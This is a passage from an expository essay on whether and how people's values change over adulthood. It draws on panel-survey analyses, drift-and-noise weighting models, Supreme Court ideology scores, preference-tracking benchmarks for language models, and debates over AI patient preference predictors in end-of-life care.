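E(*y*₃) is the expected third answer, and α is a constant. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the more recent answer. If φ is .5, an answer from four years ago predicts as well as one from two years ago, which supports the view that people's dispositions are settled. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that people update. People who answer almost at random also count as settled in this sense, because they show no updating, but their β is close to zero.

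Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40%. Most estimates of φ fell between .5 and .6.

Their example of a question with some updating is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, for which φ was .62. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were noise, about half of those people (129) should have given their second answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. By the same calculation, no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of people.

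The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating during years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership also showed updating, and there a public commitment, new friends or a physical object helps to sustain the change. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but the president had changed between surveys, so people were judging a different executive.

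Age made a consistent difference for 22 questions, and younger people usually updated more. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. Older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think hard about some subjects until they have to, as Lund had to think about the question of ageing parents because of the job in Singapore.

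In a second paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley tested the same questions with models that had to fit all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Analysing each group of respondents separately gave 536 comparisons. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Sixty-nine questions favoured settled dispositions in all three groups, and only three favoured updating in all three. Those three were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, which are habits and possessions rather than values.

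### Longer panels and small changes

A φ close to .5 over four years does not rule out changes that build up over decades. Suppose people's true positions have a variance of 1, noise adds 0.5 to the variance of each answer, and lasting change adds 0.1 every two years. The equation then gives a φ of about .57, which is typical of Kiley and Vaisey's results. But if such changes keep accumulating at random for twenty years, they add as much variance as there was at the start, and the correlation between people's true positions at the beginning and end falls to .71. Change that is barely detectable between two surveys could therefore matter a great deal to a biographer.

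Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, looked for lasting changes in 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. His model gives each person a starting level and a personal trend, which can go up or down. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model performed best on 297 measures, the settled-dispositions model on 112, and the updating model on none. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways through adulthood, but by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which is small compared with the stable differences between people.

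The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some updating on most questions, and a contest between models shows only whether there was any lasting change. Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, therefore set out to measure how much there was. They fitted a trend line to each person's answers on 609 items from seven panels and calculated:

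ω = *V*(*C*) / (*V*(*C*) + *V*(*D*))

*V*(*D*) is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people, and *V*(*C*) is the further share that comes from people moving along their own trend lines. The result, ω, excludes temporary fluctuation and measurement error. Its median was 9.4% and its maximum was 26%. It was lowest for subjects such as religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, and highest for subjects such as life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders, where circumstances had often changed.

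Fluctuation and error typically made up 22% to 37% of all variation, and lasting change only 3% to 8%. So when two of a person's answers disagree, fluctuation or error is usually the first explanation to consider. However, the method assumes that people change in a straight line, so it would count someone who converted and later converted back as mostly fluctuating. The "stable" differences also include everything that happened to people before their panel began, so adult experience could have shaped their values even if ω is small.

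### People's accounts of their own change

A record often contains the writer's own judgment of whether they have changed, and a relative may rely on it too heavily. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten. Some of the questions concerned Schwartz's ten values. People of a given age generally predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The researchers concluded that people at every age think they have largely finished changing.

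Critics object that the study compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show that any individual predicted wrongly. The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers checked remembered changes in personality against a panel study and found them realistic, but they had no such check for values. Predicted and reported change could also differ without any illusion. If a woman of 40 is equally likely to move a point towards tradition or a point away from it, her best single guess is that she will stay where she is, but at 50 she will correctly report having moved a point. And if values change as little as Lersch's average suggests, someone who predicts hardly any change will often be right.

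The evidence that people misremember their earlier views is more direct. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration, then had them join a discussion designed to change their minds. Afterwards, the students tended to recall their original opinions as close to their new ones. Gregory Markus found the same tendency in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986). Americans who tried in 1982 to recall their political positions of 1973 gave answers closer to their current views than to what they had told interviewers in 1973.

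People can also remember a change that did not happen. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had taken a study-skills course that did little for their grades. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so the course seemed to have worked. Ross later argued that people reconstruct their past from how they see themselves now and their theory about whether they should have changed. Someone who believes that character is fixed will therefore remember being more consistent than they were, and a convert may exaggerate how much they changed.

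If Lund wrote at 75 that family had always come first, the sentence would be good evidence of her values at that age but weak evidence of her values at 40. The letters she wrote at 40 are better evidence of what she valued then.

### From survey answers to old texts

If Lund's priorities were settled by 1985, an essay from that year is as informative about her in 2024 as one from 2020 on the same subject for the same readers, and discarding the older essays wastes evidence. If her priorities have changed since then, the recent texts should count for more. The surveys suggest that most adults' priorities stay close to settled on most subjects. There is more reason to discount what a person wrote before 30, or before an event that changed their daily life, unless it expresses a conviction that was always near the top of their priorities. Algorithms can calculate exact weights from an assumed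 rate of change, but the rate differs between values and between people, and the population average may not fit Lund.

Changes in a writer's subjects and readers can also be mistaken for changes in values. This is less of a problem in panel surveys, where respondents answer the same question in much the same setting each time. One despairing letter after a funeral would stand out as temporary, but after a lasting move from a magazine to a town forum, everything Lund wrote would resemble her latest text more than her earliest. Kiley and Vaisey's equation, applied to scores from her essays and posts, would then give a high φ, suggesting that she had updated her values even if only her audience had changed.

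Lund's 600 letters to her sister are better evidence, since the recipient stayed the same for forty years. If she put independence first in about 30% of them in both the 1980s and the 2010s, her apparent conversion probably came from the change of audience. If that share fell steadily after her parents became ill, while she kept writing about the same kinds of choice, a lasting change in her values is more likely.

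## Methods for following a person whose views change

If Lund's letters to her sister do show a lasting change, someone who wants to know what she valued in 2024 should give recent letters more weight. How much more depends on how fast her views changed and how well a single letter reflects them. A simple statistical model calculates exact weights from those two quantities.

### Drift, noise and the weight of old texts

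Suppose Lund wrote one letter a year and a reader has scored each for how strongly it puts independence first. Let θₜ be her real position in year *t* and *y*ₜ the score of that year's letter:

- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + drift, where the drift has variance *q*
- *y*ₜ = θₜ + noise, where the noise has variance *r*

Drift carries over into later letters, while noise, such as a passing mood, affects only one letter. Without noise (*r* = 0), this is the active updating model that Kiley and Vaisey tested, and without drift (*q* = 0), it is their model of settled dispositions.

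The reader keeps a running estimate and revises it with each letter. Let *P* be the variance of the reader's uncertainty about Lund's position just before opening the new one. The best revision is:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (new score − old estimate), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *r*)

The more uncertain a reader is, therefore, the further their estimate moves towards the new letter. Reading the letter reduces the uncertainty to *Kr*, and a year of drift then adds *q*.

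If the person's views don't drift, the reader's uncertainty only shrinks. If the reader starts with no opinion, the second letter gets a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and the fortieth 1/40. Each new letter also reduces the weight of the earlier ones, so all forty end up counting equally.

With drift, *P* settles at the level where each year adds as much uncertainty as each letter removes. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, that level is 1. The new letter then gets a weight of 1/2 and cuts the uncertainty to 0.5, and drift restores it to 1. Each revision halves the weight of older letters, so the weights from newest to oldest are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If *q* is 1/12, *P* settles at 1/3, the newest letter gets a weight of 1/4, and each revision leaves older letters with three-quarters of their previous weight.

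| Letter | No drift, 40 letters | *q* = 1/12 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's | 2.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Last year's | 2.5% | 18.8% | 25% |
| From two years ago | 2.5% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| All those at least five years old | 87.5% | 23.7% | 3.1% |

Drift also limits how much a long record can reveal about a person's current views. With *q* at 0.5, the uncertainty after each letter never falls below 0.5, the level two letters would give if Lund's views were fixed. With *q* at 1/12, even an endless correspondence would reveal Lund's current views no more precisely than four letters would if those views were fixed.

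If *q* is too high, the estimate will mostly follow Lund's moods, and one despairing letter after a funeral will move it halfway to despair. If *q* is too low, the estimate will lag years behind a real change. In panel surveys, lasting change is usually small compared with fluctuation, which favours weights that fall slowly as evidence ages for most adults. The weights only help to estimate what Lund thinks now. How much her earlier views should count in a decision is a separate, moral question.

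### Estimating a view held in the past

A biographer may want to know what Lund valued in 1995, not 2024. Letters from 1996 and 1997 are also evidence, because she cannot have drifted far in a year or two. Statisticians call using later data in this way *smoothing*. In the middle of a long record, with *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 1, the 1995 letter gets a weight of 1/3, those from 1994 and 1996 get 1/6 each, and those from 1993 and 1997 get 1/12 each. Including the later letters lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.5 to 0.33.

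Smoothing uses Lund's 1997 letter as evidence of what she thought in 1997, and so indirectly of what she thought in 1995. Unlike using a 2020 letter in which she recalls her 1995 views, this does not rely on her memory.

### Sudden changes

Some changes happen too quickly for a drift model to track. Suppose the scale now measures how strongly Lund puts family first, and her position was 0 for many years, then rose to 1 in the year her father had a stroke. With *q* at 0.5, the running estimate reaches only 1/2 that year, 3/4 the next and 7/8 the year after. Smoothing also uses later letters, so its estimate for the last year before the stroke is already 1/3, and Lund wrongly appears to have begun changing before the stroke happened.

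A *change-point* model instead assumes that her position switched once, on some date, and was otherwise constant. It estimates her position on each side of the switch by averaging only the letters from that side. If ten letters follow the switch, the variance of the estimate is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the drift model.

The size of the jump helps show which model fits better. With *q* at 0.5, a typical yearly step is about 0.7, and Lund would move three points or more in one year about once in 45,000 years. An analyst could raise *q* to make such a jump plausible, but that would make the estimates for all the quiet years erratic. With a change-point model, anyone who tries every possible date will find one that seems to divide pure noise into two periods, so the improvement in fit has to be large before it counts as evidence. A real break may also reflect a change of audience, such as Lund's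 move from the magazine to the town forum.

### Counting years instead of texts

Most people write more in some years than in others, so a simple count of their texts mainly reflects the periods when they wrote most. If 90 texts from one decade put independence first and ten from the next put family first, independence comes first in 90% of the texts but in only one of the two decades.

Recency weights can make this worse. Lund wrote about 80 forum posts a year. If an analyst gives her latest post a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on, her last ten posts get 99.9% of the weight, and the estimate of her values rests almost entirely on six or seven weeks of forum arguments. The model should instead allow for drift in her views according to the time between posts, with almost none between two posts from the same afternoon.

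Eighty posts from one year should count for more than one post, but not eighty times as much. Posts from the same year share a controversy, an audience and perhaps a difficult period in the person's life. If half of the noise variance is common to the whole year, averaging more posts from that year doesn't reduce that half, so the eighty posts provide about as much information as two posts from separate years.

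### Supreme Court justices

Researchers have applied this kind of model to the US Supreme Court, whose members often vote on hundreds of cases over decades. Martin and Quinn point out in *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court* that most scholars had assumed justices keep the same policy positions throughout their careers. Most measures gave each justice a single score, but Martin–Quinn scores give each justice a new position every term. They combine a voting model like the one used for legislators with the assumption that a justice's position drifts from one term to the next.

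In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (2007), Epstein, Martin and colleagues examined the terms from 1937 to 2005 and found that virtually every justice serving since the 1930s had moved left or right, some changing direction several times. New justices generally voted as the president who appointed them would have expected, but most began to fluctuate before they had served ten years. The team calculated that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her initial preferences, she would probably not have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school. A prediction based only on her early votes would therefore probably have been wrong about one of her most important later ones. In *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences About Supreme Court Justices* (2008), the same team noted that decades of research had not settled whether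 a justice's first few terms reliably predict later votes.

The main difficulty is that the cases change as well as the justices. Suppose a justice wants to leave the law as it is. In one decade, litigants ask the Court to extend a liberal precedent, and she votes with the conservatives. In the next, they ask it to overturn the same precedent, and she votes with the liberals. Her votes have moved left without any change in her views.

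The voting model estimates a position for each case as well as each justice, which corrects for some of this. But votes depend only on where the justices stand relative to the cases. If every case moved one step to the right and the justices stayed still, the votes would be the same as if every justice had moved one step to the left. Comparisons between eras therefore depend on the model's assumption that justices drift gradually.

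Harry Blackmun, the standard example of a justice who drifted, said that the Court had moved and he had not. Comparing his votes on a single issue avoids much of the problem with the mix of cases. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, and in 1994 he announced that he would no longer take part in maintaining the death penalty. His position as a judge had changed, but his 1972 dissent already said he abhorred the punishment, so he may have changed his mind about what a judge is entitled to do about it rather than whether it is wrong.

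Farnsworth (2007), in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*, criticised the finding of drift. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, he argued that the results show only that the justices' behaviour changed, not why the changes matter. Blackmun's case supports a related caution about inferring values, because a changed score does not identify what changed in the person.

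### Inverse reinforcement learning when priorities move

Most IRL methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same throughout the record. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, dropped that assumption to study how American doctors matched donated livers with patients between 1995 and 2020. The records contain eight features of each possible match, including the patient's age, whether the patient was on dialysis and whether the blood types were incompatible.

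The researchers treat each match as a *contextual bandit* problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with visible features and learns from the results which features matter. At time *t* the doctors hold beliefs βₜ, a set of weights with one for each feature. For any particular organ, they act on weights ρₜ that vary somewhat around βₜ. The chance that patient *a* receives the organ is then:

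P(*a*) ∝ exp(α × Σ ρₜₖ*x*ₖ(*a*))

Here *x*ₖ(*a*) is feature *k* of the match with patient *a*, ρₜₖ is the weight on that feature, and α measures how reliably the doctors choose the best match. This is the same Boltzmann model as before, except that the weights can change over time.

One version of the method assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they see how transplants turn out. The records don't show how the doctors judged each outcome, so the algorithm has to infer that too. The other version assumes only that βₜ drifts in small random steps. It alternates between drawing plausible values of ρₜ for each decision and redrawing the whole path of βₜ to fit them. The estimate of each point on the path uses later decisions as well as earlier ones, so this is a form of smoothing.

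Hüyük and colleagues want policymakers to be able to check whether a new guideline has worked. In their example, doctors rely on feature C, and a guideline tells them to consider A and B instead. The estimated weights might show that A became important but B did not. A rival method detects change points and fits a separate reward function to each stretch between them. It suits a rule that everyone adopts at once, but it shares no information between neighbouring stretches. To test the methods on different kinds of change, the researchers simulated decision-makers who learned steadily, switched all at once, or learned and then partly reverted.

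The Bayesian version explains changes in behaviour by changes in knowledge. The doctors want good outcomes throughout and gradually learn which patients benefit most. Many changes of opinion happen this way. Lund might come to support the flood wall because she cares more about the town than she used to, or because an engineer's report has convinced her that the wall would work, and both explanations fit the same choices. The drift version assumes neither cause, so it can describe how her priorities moved but not whether her goals or her knowledge changed. A reader would need the reasons she gave at the time to tell which it was.

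A later method, *IBCB* (2024), learns from the same kind of evolving record when decisions come in batches. It solves a single optimisation problem instead of repeatedly sampling possible histories. On one measure of fit to test data, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.82 for an IRL method and 0.78 for a simple classifier.

### Language models and real people's records

A language model that reads forty years of someone's papers has no explicit setting for *q* or *r*, so only tests can show whether it gives recent items suitable weight. The tests so far have all measured how well models predict wording, tastes or opinions, rather than values in Schwartz's sense. All three can change while a person's basic priorities stay the same.

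Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, collected product reviews and scientific abstracts, ordered each person's texts by date, and scored how similar they were to one another, with 1 meaning identical. The average score fell from 0.488 for reviews written less than a week apart to 0.438 for those more than two years apart. For abstracts, it fell from 0.423 within the same year to 0.357 after more than ten years.

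The researchers then gave a language model different batches of texts and measured how well it predicted what the person wrote next. The scores in the table are cross-entropies, which are lower when the model assigns the real text a higher probability.

| Texts given to the model | Product reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent batch | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier batch | 2.474 | 2.041 |
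| The person's oldest batch | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Another person's batch | 2.539 | 2.058 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |

The most recent texts improved the model's predictions most in both collections. Compared with using no personal material, they raised the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word by about 7% for reviews and 5% for abstracts. The oldest reviews still helped a little, but the oldest abstracts made predictions slightly worse.

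Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that preferences shift, but the simpler explanation for the abstracts is that scientists change projects. A biologist's latest abstract is often about the same experiment as the next one, while an abstract from fifteen years ago may be about another organism. Reviewers likewise buy different things as their children grow up. The result justifies giving recent writing more weight when predicting what someone will write, but it is little help in deciding how quickly to discount old evidence of what they value.

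WASP reads a person's texts in batches and carries a compact representation of the person from one batch to the next. A learned gate controls how much of the old representation is kept, much as 1 − *K* does in the drift model. WASP predicted both kinds of text slightly better than a version without these updates. For example, it scored 0.405 instead of 0.401 on a measure of word overlap with the real abstracts.

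Opinions are closer to values than wording is. In *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules, and the researchers kept data from 54 of them. Models read a person's interview and had to infer the person's current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. They also had to predict how the person would respond to a new situation, such as a rule that operators keep footage for only two days and check it only after problems.

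The models' best scores were 77.6% for current beliefs and 68.6% for new situations. When 13 participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 84.8% and 85.7% of the time on the two tasks. The models came fairly close to people's own consistency on current beliefs but fell well short of it on new situations. The second task was also marked leniently, since a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. If people's answers were evenly spread, random guesses on a five-point scale would count as correct about half the time.

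Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy. With the full interview, accuracy on current beliefs was about five points higher, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance, and accuracy on new situations hardly changed. The subject of the interview mattered more. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received the same person's interview on a different subject, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 58.6% on current beliefs and from 63.1% to 44.6% on new situations. The researchers conclude that models were matching statements on the same topic rather than inferring how the person thinks. The study covers immediate reactions to imagined changes, so it doesn't test whether a model could follow a person's views over twenty years.

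### Answering as someone would have on a given date

A biographer might ask a model what Lund would have said about the flood wall in 1993. The model would have to ignore later events, including whether the wall held. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested something similar with surveys that followed a group of Americans during the pandemic, from April 2020 to January 2021. They gave models a person's background and answers from one survey, then asked them to predict that person's other answers. Some prompts also included the survey's date and an account of events at the time.

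The extra information made almost no difference. For the August 2020 survey, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 across all conditions, even when the prompt described an invented "BEIGUO pandemic" or gave a false date. Two other models were just as steady, while gpt-oss-120b did somewhat worse with past dates or the invented pandemic. The models had usually processed the information, since they answered questions about the date and events correctly. Zhang and Ma conclude that using such digital twins is hard to defend for judgments tied to a particular historical moment.

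The design makes this conclusion less certain. The personal material already included the participant's answers about COVID-19 and that year's protests from the same survey. When a participant has already described their fear of infection in August 2020, stating the date adds little. A harder test would give the model only material from before the pandemic, then ask what the person thought in April and in August. Lund's biographer is in that position whenever the record has a gap, and should not assume that adding "it is 1993" to the prompt will make the model infer Lund's views as they were that year.

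### Tests on invented users

Researchers rarely know when or why a real person's preference changed, but they can know both if they invent the person. The 200 users in *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) are synthetic, but their histories come from more than a million real reactions to social media posts. For an earlier dataset, researchers had pooled groups of about ten people with similar interests and drawn new users from each pool to protect privacy.

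The researchers sorted 1,554 sustained interests by how they developed. In 77% of cases the user kept returning to the subject, in 13% the interest faded, in 8% a new interest grew, and in 1% it appeared as a short burst. A "user" blended from ten people may seem to change interests when the data switch from one person to another. The figures also cover only 30 days of attention on social media, which shifts much faster than values do.

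In one test, models answered questions after a person's temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a summary it had revised as the history unfolded, and in 51.4% when a search tool fetched stored facts that seemed relevant to the question. Such a search can return a fact about cruises for a question about holidays even when the fact is out of date.

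*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studied the same mistake with 360 invented users, each with six months of conversations. One user likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

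The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had got wrong without seeing the history. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers were the outdated preference, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Every model showed both patterns, but the differences are small, so a failure to update explains only a little of the benchmark's difficulty.

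In a smaller test of 200 questions, the researchers gave the models only the conversations that bore on the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, slightly below their scores with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models therefore had the relevant evidence but failed to infer the new preference from it. People could usually infer it from the old preference and the conversation about the life event. At least two of three panelists picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

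Whether real people change in this way is less clear. To decide how often the invented users should change, the researchers asked 160 real people to rate everyday preferences, such as those about food, planning and styles of work, that a planned experience might affect. The participants rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these ratings may have moved only because people's answers vary even when nothing has happened. Even if every change were real, an assistant that assumed a large change after every event would usually be wrong.

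Shortening the record did not help. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when the models saw only the ten most recent messages. BM25, which searches by matching words, did no better, and found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. Such conversations describe an event such as a promotion or a diagnosis but never mention the preference it changed. If Lund's relatives searched her letters for where she wanted to live, they could miss the one in which she wrote only that her sister could no longer manage the stairs.

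## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Lund can no longer tell her relatives what she would want, so they have to infer it. Hospitals often ask families to do the same about medical treatment. At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, but only about 5% of patients can make such decisions themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. If the patient wrote an advance directive, a document setting out wishes for this situation, doctors should follow it. Otherwise a surrogate, usually the next of kin, applies *substituted judgment*, making the choice the patient would have made. A surrogate who knows little about the patient's preferences decides according to the patient's best interests instead.

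Substituted judgment requires more than predicting what a patient would choose. If a patient always refused drips because she was terrified of needles, the best prediction is that she would refuse again. But Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that the aim is to find the treatment that fits her deeper values, and that a morbid fear of needles is no reason to withhold a drug. Someone therefore has to decide which of her likely choices would be mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle that. The standard is also based on what she valued when she could last decide for herself. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about whether those values should outweigh what she seems to want now.

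### How often surrogates are right

Nobody can check a surrogate's prediction against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers study patients who can still answer. The patient reads about an imagined illness and chooses a treatment, and the surrogate separately predicts the choice. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a scenario in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

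*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72%, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for those involving dementia.

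Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than the legal next of kin. Earlier conversations about treatment made no difference in the pooled results either, though some individual studies found a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one from 1994 that linked such conversations to a 29% increase in accuracy, and one from 1997 in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss values with a researcher.

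Surrogates can also score highly while knowing little about the individual. In a separate study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% of them were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused. A useful predictor has to recognise people like those five, because doctors can guess what the majority wants without help.

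### How consistent patients are

Patients' preferences can change over time. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, point out that policies promoting advance directives implicitly assume that people's choices stay the same even when their health changes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them three times to rate the importance of six aims. Ratings of comfort were stable for 86% of participants, and at least 80% were stable on each of four other aims, such as remaining independent. Only 61% (33 of 54 people) were stable on extending life, the aim that matters most in decisions about life support.

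This inconsistency limits how well any predictor can do. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question about treatment the same way on two occasions 80% of the time. If each answer reflects a settled view apart from occasional, independent slips, the chance *p* that an answer matches that view satisfies:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8

The solution is about 0.89, so even a predictor that identified everyone's settled view would score only about 89%. If some of the disagreements are lasting changes of mind, a predictor that relies on old material will do worse.

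### From demographic groups to one person's papers

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule that used no information about the individual could predict patients' wishes as accurately as surrogates did. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise. The researchers used this finding as their rule and applied it to scenarios from the earlier studies. Many of these gave no probabilities, so the rule predicted acceptance when the description of the patient's prospects was positive and refusal when it was negative. It was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time on the same scenarios. Wishes in these scenarios were probably easier to predict than average, since many involved familiar situations such as comas.

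The tie is less impressive for the individual patient. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts their wishes correctly but is wrong about anyone who would want to be kept alive.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea, but surrogates wanted to keep control of the decision. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

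Critics objected that even an accurate predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using it to sentencing an offender according to how often people of the same race reoffend. On this view, a decision about resuscitation should depend on what disposes this particular patient to want or refuse it.

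Brian Earp and his colleagues designed their proposal to meet this objection. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on material specific to the patient, such as emails, posts and earlier treatment decisions. They call it the P4 and argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons and values more directly. Families and doctors would treat its output as one more piece of evidence and remain responsible for the decision.

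Earp and colleagues had not completed a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in 2026. They cite a similar system, built by two of those critics with somewhat different methods, that had an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. They also cite the interview simulations by Park and colleagues, and suggest that 85% accuracy would far exceed what most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in that study is the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own answers. The model's accuracy before that division, 69.4% in the study's latest version, is the figure to compare with the surrogates' 68%, and it comes from survey questions rather than medical choices.

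### What a digital footprint contains about illness and dying

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines what a search of one patient's messages might find. The results include an email to a sister about not wanting to live attached to machines, an organ-donor registration, a message to a partner during an illness scare and a comment on a news story about a remarkable recovery. Something had to prompt nearly all of these, such as the scare or the news story. A person with equally firm views but no such prompt might leave no record of them.

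Such remarks also tend to concern extreme cases. Someone who writes that they would never want to live on a machine has not said whether they would accept one for a week, or whether they would take antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced dementia. People who are very ill probably also write less, so the record may be thinnest when their views are most likely to change. A model fine-tuned on Lund's papers would be trained on a hundred essays and perhaps a few lines about her father's stroke. Those lines might show what she wanted for him but not for herself.

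Several critics of the P4 argue that people curate their posts or hold back for fear of judgment. Earp and colleagues reply that formal planning has the same problem, because a patient may stress family or religion in front of relatives and play down a wish for personal freedom. Earp and colleagues would also use interviews, questionnaires and health records, but health records are selective too. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that they reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could therefore mistake distrust of a hospital for a wish for every possible treatment.

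### Sharadin's objections

Sharadin doubts that the P4 would work at all. He notes that no amount of data would let a weather model predict medical preferences, and he sees no reason why training a language model to predict the next piece of text should enable it to predict treatment choices. Earp and colleagues answer that language models already infer other kinds of preference well, and that only experiments can show whether this ability extends to medicine. The results from Park and colleagues support both sides. The interviews improved predictions of survey answers but did little to improve predictions of choices involving real money, and it is unclear which of the two a decision about life support resembles more.

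A model's answer can also change with the wording, punctuation or politeness of the question. Earp and colleagues suggest testing prompts systematically and combining the answers to several versions, and note that framing affects people too. Combining answers would make the output steadier, but it would not correct an error that comes from the patient's papers and so affects the answer to every version.

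Sharadin also asks which emails and posts the model should learn from, since different selections could lead to different predictions. Earp and colleagues would let patients choose the material in advance, or leave the choice to a surrogate if the patient had not made one. This deals with consent, but it lets the patient or surrogate edit the record, and someone who excludes embarrassing private messages may exclude the most candid ones.

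His moral objection is that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people easier to predict. Video recommendations may change people's tastes as well as reflect them, and he fears that a medical predictor could do the same. This worry hardly applies to a patient who is already unconscious, but it is more serious for a system that people use while they can still decide, such as one that drafts their advance directives. In the study by Yun and colleagues, a model's explanation made one man doubt his own answer.

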